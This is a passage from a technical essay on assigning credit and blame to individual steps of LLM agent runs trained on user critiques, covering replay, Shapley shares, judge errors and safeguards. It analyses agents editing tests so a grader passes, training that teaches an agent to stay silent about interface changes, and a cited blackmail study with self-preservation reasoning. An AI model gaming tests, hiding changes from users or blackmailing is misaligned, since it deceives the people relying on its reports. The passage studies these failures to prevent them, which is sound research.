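The developer also has to choose what replaces the original step. The simplest choice is to let the agent decide again, but it may make the same decision. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which applies the same idea to sentences in a model's reasoning, therefore counts only the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one.

A critique can supply the replacement directly, as in "you should have checked who calls the function". However, an agent may not follow up on an idea it would not have had itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning changed its decisions little, while sentences with the same purpose that the model had produced itself at that point had larger effects. Inserting a search for callers may work better than inserting a sentence, since the search returns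 a list of files that the agent can use.

### Early steps and joint mistakes

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes two ways replay can mislead. The first is that changing an early step also makes the agent redo every later decision. Suppose that only step 4 of the date-parsing run matters, that the agent renames the parameter there 70% of the time, and that renaming it always makes the run fail. If the agent decides step 1 again, it also decides step 4 again, and avoids the renaming in 30% of continuations. Compared with the original run, which failed, reading the failing test in step 1 seems to have an effect of 30 percentage points. Steps 2, 3 and 4 show the same effect, and steps 5 to 8 show none.

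Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, the *point of commitment*, which here is step 4. It would be step 6 if the agent could still have rescued the run by restoring the old name. The placebo in ReplayRCA addresses the same problem differently. Continuations from step 1 pass 30% of the time whether or not the agent repeats its original action there, so the difference is zero.

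The second problem arises when two steps cause a failure only together. Suppose an agent deletes a backup at one step and overwrites the original file at another. Either mistake alone would be harmless. If the agent decides either step again, it repeats that mistake 30% of the time, so the failure rate is:

- 100% if both original actions stay in place
- 30% if one stays and the agent decides the other again
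- 9% if the agent decides both again

If the agent decides either step again while the other is kept, the failure rate falls by 70 points. Adding the two effects gives 140 points of blame, but deciding both steps again lowers the rate by only 91. Measuring each step's effect when the other is also decided again gives a total that is too low, at 21 points each, or 42 together.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over these situations. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ steps, and let $v(S)$ be the failure rate when the steps in $S$ keep their original actions and the agent decides the rest again. The share of step $i$ is

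$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the increase in the failure rate from also fixing step $i$. The fraction weights each set so that every order of fixing the steps counts equally. In the example, each step gets the average of 70 and 21, or 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to 91.

In a simulation with the same total, Shah's program estimated shares of 44 and 45 points for the two steps and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. The program was tested only on small artificial models with known causes. The number of possible sets of steps doubles with each added step, so the program samples orders of steps at random, but a 70-turn run would still take a lot of computation.

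### Letting a judge choose where to replay

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents ProVer, a method that uses replay during training. A judge model compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The judge does not decide how much credit the segment gets.

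The trainer restores the state before the segment and the state after it, and runs eight fresh continuations from each. If $\hat V_{\text{pre}}$ and $\hat V_{\text{post}}$ are the two success rates, every token that the agent wrote in the segment gets the advantage

$$A = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \max\big(0,\; \hat V_{\text{post}} - \hat V_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

The rest of the attempt keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage. If three of eight continuations starting before the segment succeed, and six of eight starting after it succeed, the bonus is 0.375.

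The table shows average success over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. The critic in the third row is the same model as ProVer's judge, but its scores go directly into training.

| Training method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO plus a critic's step scores | 54.3% | 62.3% |
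| ProVer with random segments | not tested | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

ProVer gained 5.4 and 4.3 points over GRPO, and generated 2% to 17% more text with the larger model. Neither extra attempts alone nor replaying random segments helped. On the search questions, replaying showed a positive effect for 62.5% of the segments the judge chose and 19.5% of random ones.

With eight continuations on each side, some of these bonuses are due to chance. If a segment makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time from either state, the estimate is positive in about 40% of cases. ProVer only adds credit, and only in successful attempts, so a complaint could never lower a step's advantage. A version for critiques could use the user's claim to choose the segment and allow negative effects to count.

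*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the survey cited earlier) gives more reason for caution about how well models choose steps. Its audit replayed 172 turns from ALFWorld runs by a 7-billion-parameter agent, with 160 continuations per turn (27,520 in total). Even with that many, replay did not rank the steps reliably. Two independent sets of continuations gave similar effect sizes (correlation 0.74), but their rankings agreed much less (0.33). One likely reason is that many steps have almost no effect, so chance decides their order.

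A judge model's scores agreed only modestly with replay. The median rank correlation within a run was 0.114, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Noise in the replays probably explains part of the disagreement.

Zhang also tested whether step scores help to rescue runs. Trying a selected alternative action at positions chosen by score raised success by 8.54 points over repeating the original action at the same positions. The advantage over trying alternatives at random positions was only 3.33 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Much of the gain may therefore come from trying a different action at any position, rather than from the scores finding important steps.

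Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found a similar result in training. Their agent handled customer-service tasks that needed five to eight linked tool calls, and the database usually recorded progress only at the last call. They gave the agent a single training update, with the same reward either spread evenly over the turns or concentrated on some of them. The average score on new tasks was 0.563 when credit was spread evenly, 0.510 when it went to the turns that showed progress, and 0.513 when it went to random turns. ProVer may avoid this problem because it leaves the ordinary credit on all the other steps.

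A developer who trains on attributed critiques should also train a second model with the same amount of credit or blame placed on random steps. Without that comparison, the developer can't tell whether an improvement came from accurate attribution or only from the extra training signal.

### Causing a result and deserving criticism

Replay measures a step's effect on the outcome the developer chooses to score. If that outcome differs from what the user cares about, an accurate replay can still reward the wrong step.

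If the grader in the date-parsing run accepts edited tests, replay would credit step 6 with the 11 points assumed earlier, and ProVer would reinforce the step the user criticized. Replacing that step with the user's preferred action does not help much. If restoring the old name passes as often as editing the tests, the edits have a measured effect of zero and still receive no penalty.

Philosophers and computer scientists have long separated causing a result from deserving blame for it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient, but who may not be to blame if nobody could have expected the side effect. In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets. That marksman alone caused the death, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10, because none of them knew who had the live bullets.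 This definition of blame still leaves out intentions and the available alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

The same gap appears with agents. If no other code had used the old parameter name, renaming the parameter in step 4 would have broken nothing, and replay would show no effect. The user could still fairly object that the agent hadn't checked for other uses. Conversely, an agent that follows a wrong instruction in the project's documentation may cause the whole failure without having done anything a user would criticize.

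Several steps can also pass the test in the same run. In one 44-step case from ReplayRCA, an agent handling a late delivery failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43, which raised success by 60 to 80 points. Two others proposed looking up an order at step 34, which raised success by 60 points. Canale and Soulis accept both repairs because they measure whether a repair works. But a user who complains that the agent never looked up the order is referring only to step 34.

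A replay for critiques would have to score whether the user's claim still applies to the new run. Shah's program already allows this in principle, because the developer supplies the function that scores the outcome. For the date-parsing critique, the questions could be:

| Claim | What to check in each continuation |
|---|---|
| "The parsing fix is right" | Does the program parse the dates correctly? |
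| "You should have checked who calls the function" | Did the agent search for callers before any renaming? |
| "You shouldn't have touched the tests" | Are the existing test files unchanged? |
| "I only learned about the interface change from your last message" | Did the agent report any interface change before moving on? |

A program can answer the first and third questions. The other two may need a model to read the run, and Shah warns that models used as judges add their own noise.

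Macar and colleagues scored replays by conduct in this way, using a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They restarted a model's reasoning from each sentence 100 times, and another model judged whether each response was blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan affected the decision more than sentences about self-preservation, which had little effect. The researchers also found that a model often returns to an idea after it has been removed. Similarly, an agent prevented from editing the tests at step 6 might edit them at step 9, so the check has to cover the rest of the run.

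Scoring by conduct is most useful when a claim does not name the action at fault. "You shouldn't have touched the tests" does name it, so replay trivially shows that the test files change whenever the agent carries out step 6. Replay could also show that searching for callers at step 4 would usually have prevented the edits. For "Our plugins will break now", it could show which decision broke them, but the developer would need some plugins to test or a reliable substitute.

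### When a run cannot be restored

Coding agents are relatively easy to replay because they usually work in a container whose files a developer can copy, but a copy may still leave something out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested saved states in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. The restored runs differed from the original continuation in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed.

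Five copies of each state always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Saving the missing position made all 24 states match the original. The final grade was the same throughout, but the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real agent. Before interpreting a replay, a developer should restore the run without changing anything and check that it matches the original.

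Some actions can't be undone. ReplayRCA can reverse refunds, cancellations and emails because its shop is a simulation, and Shah excludes tools with real side effects. In sessions with a user, the user might have replied differently if the agent had acted differently, so a replay needs a simulated user. The simulated user's reactions may not match those of the person who wrote the critique.

Giving a model the text of the log and asking it to continue does not restore the environment either. Zhang's survey proves that a log can be consistent with opposite conclusions about the same action. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its runs, always because of a fault that the log does not record, and every run succeeds. If the restarts rescued the faulty servers, restarting helps on average. If those servers would have recovered anyway and a restart would have broken the healthy ones,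 restarting does harm on average. The log is identical in both cases.

*Hindsight credit* avoids re-running anything. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the agent's own model how a successful run ended and measure how probable it then finds each action. If $h_t$ is that probability for step $t$, averaged over the action's tokens and sharpened, the step's weight in a run of $T$ steps is

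$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k},\; C_{\min},\; C_{\max}\right)$$

where the two limits prevent extreme weights. Their method, HCAPO, multiplies the discounted final reward by this weight, normalizes the result, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised success from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop.

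These gains do not show that the weights reflect each action's effect. The formula compares an action with the other actions in the run. It does not compare the action's probability with and without the ending, as self-distillation does with a hint. A routine command can therefore get a high weight just because it is easy to predict. Zhang tested how much the ending contributes by training two versions of a similar method, one with the ending hidden from the scoring model. The version with the ending visible was 1.56 points ahead after three updates and 1.56 points behind after six. Each gap is two tasks out of 128, from one short training run per version.

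Hindsight credit starts from the task's reward, so for critiques it has the same limit as replay scored by tests. HCAPO also sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful runs, so if the date-parsing run passed, the method could add credit to the test edits but not remove any.

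## What the agent learns when credit goes to the wrong step

The last sentence of the date-parsing critique, "I only learned about the interface change from your last message", mentions the final report, but the complaint is about the silence before it. Suppose a judge goes by the wording and cites step 8, but places the other three claims correctly. Under DRACO's rule, the praised fix in step 3 has quality 1, steps 4, 6 and 8 have quality 0, and the four uncited steps get the average, 1/4. If the run's advantage is −1, the weights are 0 for the fix, 1 for each blamed step and 3/4 for each uncited step. The weights add up to 6 across the eight steps, so each blamed step gets $-8/6 \approx -1.33$.

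Training now discourages the honest report as strongly as it discourages the renaming and the test edits. If the claim had been assigned to step 4, the report would have received −1.0, like any other uncited step. The error also reduces the penalty on the two real faults from −1.5 to −1.33. In an above-average run, the same error removes all the report's reinforcement, giving it 0 instead of +1.0.

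If the agent had left the renaming out of its report, the user would not have known about it and would not have made this complaint. If the wrong citation is repeated often enough, the agent therefore learns not to report. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

Part of the pressure to stay silent remains even if the judge cites every step correctly. DRACO scores the honest run at −0.5 for one pass and three fails. A silent run that avoids one of those fails scores −0.33. To close this gap, the developer has to turn the complaint that only the honest run drew into a criterion, such as "reports an interface change before moving on", and apply it to every attempt, so that the silent run fails it too.

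### What other errors train

The table compares the wrong citation of step 8 with two other errors. Each cell gives a step's advantage in a run at −1, then in a run at +1.

| Step | Correct citations | Last claim on step 8 | Step 4's claims on step 5 | Test complaint read as praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Corrects the parsing | 0 / +3.0 | 0 / +4.0 | 0 / +3.0 | 0 / +1.5 |
| 4. Renames the parameter | −1.5 / 0 | −1.33 / 0 | −1.0 / +1.0 | −3.0 / 0 |
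| 5. Runs the tests | −1.0 / +1.0 | −1.0 / +1.0 | −1.5 / 0 | −1.0 / +1.0 |
| 6. Edits three tests | −1.5 / 0 | −1.33 / 0 | −1.5 / 0 | 0 / +1.5 |
| 8. Reports the changes | −1.0 / +1.0 | −1.33 / 0 | −1.0 / +1.0 | −1.0 / +1.0 |

If a judge attaches the criticism of the renaming to step 5, where the tests failed, instead of to the renaming itself, the two steps swap advantages and the agent learns to run the tests less often. Penalties can also fall on too late a step when there is no critique. GiGPO derives step credit from outcomes, and when Zhu and colleagues checked it, the step it penalized most usually came several steps after the one their judge had marked as decisive.

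A reward based on tests partly protects against this. An agent that stops running tests will deliver more broken code and fail more often, so its reward will fall. The reward doesn't protect the final report in this way, because the report cannot change the test results.

A judge that mistakes a complaint for praise does more harm than one that misses the complaint. It could misread a sarcastic "great, you edited the tests" this way, which in the passing run would reinforce the test edits at +1.5. If a judge reverses a fraction $r$ of claims, the average signal shrinks to $(1-r) - r = 1-2r$ of its full strength. Reversing 20% of claims therefore weakens learning as much as discarding 40%, and reversing more than half trains the agent to do the opposite of what users want.

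Bad steps can also earn credit just because the run went well. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in agents that answer questions by searching. A detector marked malformed tool calls and repeated queries. In one PPO run, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in the marked passages had positive advantages, so training reinforced them. The agent still made fewer of these mistakes as training went on, presumably because the negative advantages outweighed the positive ones. With GDPO, a relative of GRPO, the mistakes did not decline consistently and increased again late in training. In both cases, the misplaced credit came from outcome rewards and penalties, not from critiques.

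Finally, a judge may apply a complaint to steps that were fine. In mathematics, misaligned hints have suppressed correct steps in this way. When critiques become rewards, a fixed penalty for every step of a criticized run would give the agent a reason to stop early, as does judging a run by its worst step. FAULT avoids a related incentive by basing its penalty on the number of errors per step instead of the total, because longer runs accumulate more errors.

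### The expected update

A judge will seldom make the same mistake every time, so it helps to work out the average effect. Let $v_m$ be +1 if claim $m$ is praise and −1 if it is a complaint, and let $q_{mj}$ be the probability that the judge attaches it to step $j$. If each claim counts as one unit of reward, the average credit at step $j$ is

$$\bar c_j = \sum_m v_m\, q_{mj}$$

Suppose the judge assigns the complaint about late disclosure to step 4, the renaming, in 60% of cases and to step 8, the report, in 40%. On average, the complaint then contributes −0.6 to the renaming and −0.4 to the report.

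Whether −0.4 changes the agent's behaviour depends on what the alternative would have earned. Say that at step 8 the agent either reports the change, with probability $p$, or leaves it out. Call the average credit for these two actions $c_R$ and $c_S$, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of reporting, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With learning rate $\eta$, the policy gradient changes $\theta$ as follows:

- If the agent reports, $\theta$ moves by $\eta\,(1-p)$ times the credit. This happens with probability $p$.
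- If it stays silent, $\theta$ moves by $-\eta\,p$ times the credit. This happens with probability $1-p$.

Adding the two, weighted by how often they happen, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\; p\,(1-p)\,\big(c_R - c_S\big)$$

If both actions earn the same credit, the average update is zero, however large the credit is. A judge that blamed the last step of every run regardless of its content would therefore add noise without pushing the agent towards silence. But users complain about late disclosure only when the agent has reported something, so the two credits differ, with $c_R = -0.4$ and $c_S = 0$.

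If the agent starts by reporting 90% of the time and $\eta$ is 0.1, it takes about 330 such runs to bring reporting down to 50%. The change is slow at first, because $p(1-p)$ is only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and speeds up as the agent reports less consistently.

Users may also discover a fraction $d$ of the hidden changes later and complain about them. If the judge correctly blames the silence, then $c_S = -d$, and reporting declines as long as $d$ is below 0.4. The agent learns to hide changes if the judge wrongly blames honest reports more often than users discover hidden changes.

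The calculation leaves out that the correctly placed 60% of complaints make careless renaming rarer. This would slow the decline, because there would be fewer changes to report and fewer chances for the error to occur. But the agent may carry the habit of not reporting over to other kinds of changes, and nothing in this feedback would teach it to report them again.

### Scattered and systematic errors

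If the judge assigns this complaint to the wrong step in 40 of 100 critiques, and the wrong step is always step 8, the report is blamed 40 times. If the 40 errors are spread evenly over the seven steps other than step 4, each of those steps is blamed fewer than six times.

The judge is 60% accurate in both cases, but with scattered errors $c_R$ is only about −0.057. Reporting would take about 2,300 runs to fall from 90% to 50%, instead of 330, and users would need to catch only 6% of hidden changes to prevent that drop. Stray blame on earlier steps matters even less. A complaint randomly assigned to step 2 would have been assigned there whether the agent read the parser or some other file, so it favours neither action.

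Scattered errors still leave step 4 with 60% of the signal it should get. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making up for the weaker signal takes about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many critiques.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment that comes close to testing scattered errors. Its method, GACA, combines GRPO's credit for the whole run with GiGPO's credit for individual steps. GACA scores each step by how surprising the agent's response was, according to the model's own probabilities, and relies more on the step-level credit where the score is high. As a control, the researchers shuffled the scores among the steps of each run.

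| Version | ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GACA | 96.88% |
| Best fixed mixture, the same for every step | 93.05% |
| GACA with shuffled scores | 88.54% |
| Whole-attempt credit only | 85.94% |
| Step-level credit only | 84.60% |

Shuffled scores were 4.5 points worse than no scores, though the agent still learned most of the task. This fits the idea that scattered errors hinder learning, but the evidence is indirect. The scores only decided how to mix two reasonable signals, so shuffling them never attached a complaint to a step that hadn't caused the problem. The percentages also average repeated evaluations of a trained model, not repeated training runs.

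Judges' errors are probably less random than that. Gandhi and colleagues compared 60,689 verdicts by a self-judging model with GPT-5.4's verdicts on the same criteria, and the two agreed on 89.4%. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72%. Most of the disagreement was the leniency described earlier, and the self-judge failed only 1.3% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had passed. A high rate of agreement can therefore hide errors that are nearly all in the same direction. These errors were about whether a criterion had been met, and there is no comparable breakdown of which steps the judge cites wrongly.

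In DM-PRM's first attempt at WebShop, the agent learned to browse instead of buying. This is the closest example of a systematic error that builds a habit. The individual scores may have been fair, but DM-PRM mistakenly compared purchases with all other steps, which turned criticism of particular purchases into a penalty on buying in general.

A developer who watched only the task success rate could miss such a habit. Gandhi and colleagues also trained their agent on random rewards, and it solved 74.0% of tasks on AppWorld's normal split, compared with 69.4% before training and 85.3% with DRACO. So an agent can improve somewhat even when the feedback is meaningless. FAULT's agent also did well, although its largest penalty usually fell on a step other than the marked one. An agent could likewise get better at fixing bugs while getting worse at telling users what it changed.

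### Superstition

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) that accidental rewards create pointless habits. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock delivered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed behaviour so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

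Skinner argued that the bird did more often whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time food came. One bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after the food stopped. When the food returned after a later extinction, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

If an agent trained by reinforcement learning happens to list a directory before a successful fix, training makes the listing more likely. Over many attempts, the increases and decreases in the likelihood of such an irrelevant step roughly cancel, but in a small training run, chance can still leave the step somewhat more or less likely.

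Later experiments cast doubt on Skinner's account. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reports that researchers who recorded many kinds of behaviour found different pigeons doing much the same things. Most turned away from the hopper after eating, circled, and came back before the next delivery. Pigeons kept up similar behaviour near the hopper even when being there at the wrong moment meant losing the food. Chickens on the same kind of schedule scratched and pecked at the floor. These behaviours look like each species' normal way of searching for food, so accidental reinforcement seems to have played a smaller part than Skinner thought. In one study with people, only three of 20 students developed a consistent superstition.

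An odd habit in a trained agent may come from misplaced credit, or the model may have had the tendency before training and the training environment brought it out. Running the untrained model on the same tasks would help to tell these apart.

### The right step, learned too broadly

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a complaint even when the complaint is assigned to the right step. "You shouldn't have touched the tests" belongs on step 6, but the agent could learn never to edit tests, even when a user asks for new ones. The complaint leaves unclear whether the user objects to all test edits, to edits made without permission, or only to edits that make a failing test pass.

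*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) studied this problem with 100 pieces of written feedback that each applied only in some contexts, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." It measured how much better a 7-billion-parameter model followed the feedback where it applied, and how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply.

| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it does not |
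|---|---|---|
| Feedback in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on answers revised to follow the feedback | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training on pairs of original and revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In C3PO, the researchers' own method (unrelated to C3), GPT-4 writes one set of requests to which the feedback applies and another set that looks similar but to which it doesn't apply. Training teaches the model to prefer a revised answer to its original one on the first set, and to keep answering as before on the second set and on a set of unrelated requests. For the complaint about tests, the second set could include a user who asks for new tests, or one who asks for an interface change and wants the tests updated to match.

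This is direct evidence about written feedback, but the model answered single requests and took no actions. The model is also old, and newer ones may judge relevance better, but the problem has not gone away. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalized agents, treats overuse of remembered preferences as a central challenge. It checks whether a system keeps steering its answers back to the same preference, mentions private details in the wrong setting, or personalizes an answer that did not need it. It tests how agents use what they remember about a user, not how training on feedback has changed their weights.

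### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to leave a claim out when its target is too uncertain. If a correct assignment is worth $g$ and a wrong one does harm $h$, using the claim helps on average only when the probability that the assignment is correct exceeds $h/(g+h)$. In the worked example, the complaint about late disclosure had a 52% chance of concerning the silence after the renaming. That is just above the 50% threshold that applies when a wrong assignment does as much harm as a correct one does good. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%, and the developer should drop the claim or ask the user.

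FAULT similarly required its error-finding model to favor precision over recall. On held-out runs, 81% of the error types the model reported matched the reference, and it found 56% of the error types in the reference.

A strict confidence threshold would repeatedly remove claims about omissions and late disclosure, which are among the hardest to assign to a step, so the agent would never learn from them. A threshold also doesn't protect against a judge that is wrong with high confidence. The developer therefore needs to measure how often the judge is right when it reports 75% confidence, which requires a sample of critiques whose correct steps are known.

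Using several judges gives only limited protection against misplaced complaints. Suppose each of three judges assigns a complaint to step 4, the correct step, with probability 60% and to step 8 with probability 40%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is still wrong 35% of the time. Requiring all three to agree puts 22% of complaints on the right step and 6% on the wrong one, and discards the other 72%. If the judges all rely on wording, they would make the same mistake, so requiring agreement would provide almost no protection.

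Gandhi and colleagues used a rule of this kind to counter their self-judge's leniency, accepting a pass only if all three calls to the model returned one. Such a rule suits an error whose direction is known, but three calls to the same model are hardly independent. Even with the extra calls, the self-judge cost $316 for 100 training steps, compared with $1,607 for GPT-5.4.

Smaller updates average out scattered errors and give a developer more time to notice a systematic error. They don't remove the systematic error, because they shrink the effects of correct and incorrect claims by the same factor. Zhu and colleagues increased the strength of FAULT's penalties during training, then reduced it to zero, and their agent solved 91.0% of household tasks, compared with 79.1% when the strength was constant. Those runs also differed in other ways, so the schedule may not explain the whole gap.

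Limiting the direction of a credit change can have more effect than limiting its size. DRACO never reverses the sign of a step's credit, so in an above-average run no critique can penalise a step, whether it wrongly cites the honest report or rightly cites the test edits. C3 reverses positive credit inside a marked passage, scaled by how confident the model was in the action, and leaves all other credit alone. On questions that required searching, this raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 50.2% with PPO and from 48.4% to 49.2% with GDPO. C3's detector looked for mistakes that a program can recognise. If a judge of critiques wrongly marked step 8, the honest report, C3 would turn that step's positive credit into a penalty.

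Signs of some habits are visible before training starts. Fan, Zheng and colleagues averaged DM-PRM's scores for each kind of action on the first batch of runs, before any update. On ALFWorld, every kind of action that completes a task scored above the overall mean. On WebShop, choosing an option and buying both scored below it, which revealed the problem. A developer training on critiques could compute the same averages for final reports, test runs and searches. If honest reports score well below other steps, someone should read the critiques behind those scores.

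Comparing each action only with others of its kind, as on WebShop, makes the credits within each kind add up to zero. This would stop misplaced complaints from discouraging reports in general, but it would also stop correct complaints from discouraging test edits in general.

A developer can also protect honest statements directly. FAULT (Zhu et al.) applies no policy gradient to the error lists its agent writes about its own runs, since the agent could otherwise learn to report fewer errors. A developer could similarly exempt final reports from complaints, but this would also protect reports that misstate what the agent did. The exemption should therefore not apply when a check of the trajectory shows that the report is false.

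The last safeguard is to test for the habit directly. For misplaced blame on step 8, developers can give the agent new tasks that require changing an interface and check whether it tells the user. Similar sets of tasks could measure how often the agent runs the tests after an edit, and whether it still edits tests when asked. Small changes take many runs to detect. Detecting a drop in reporting from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 runs before training and 200 after.

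The tests also cover only the habits someone thought to look for. If users marked which steps they meant in a sample of their critiques, the developer could see which wrong steps the judge picks most often and write tests for those first.
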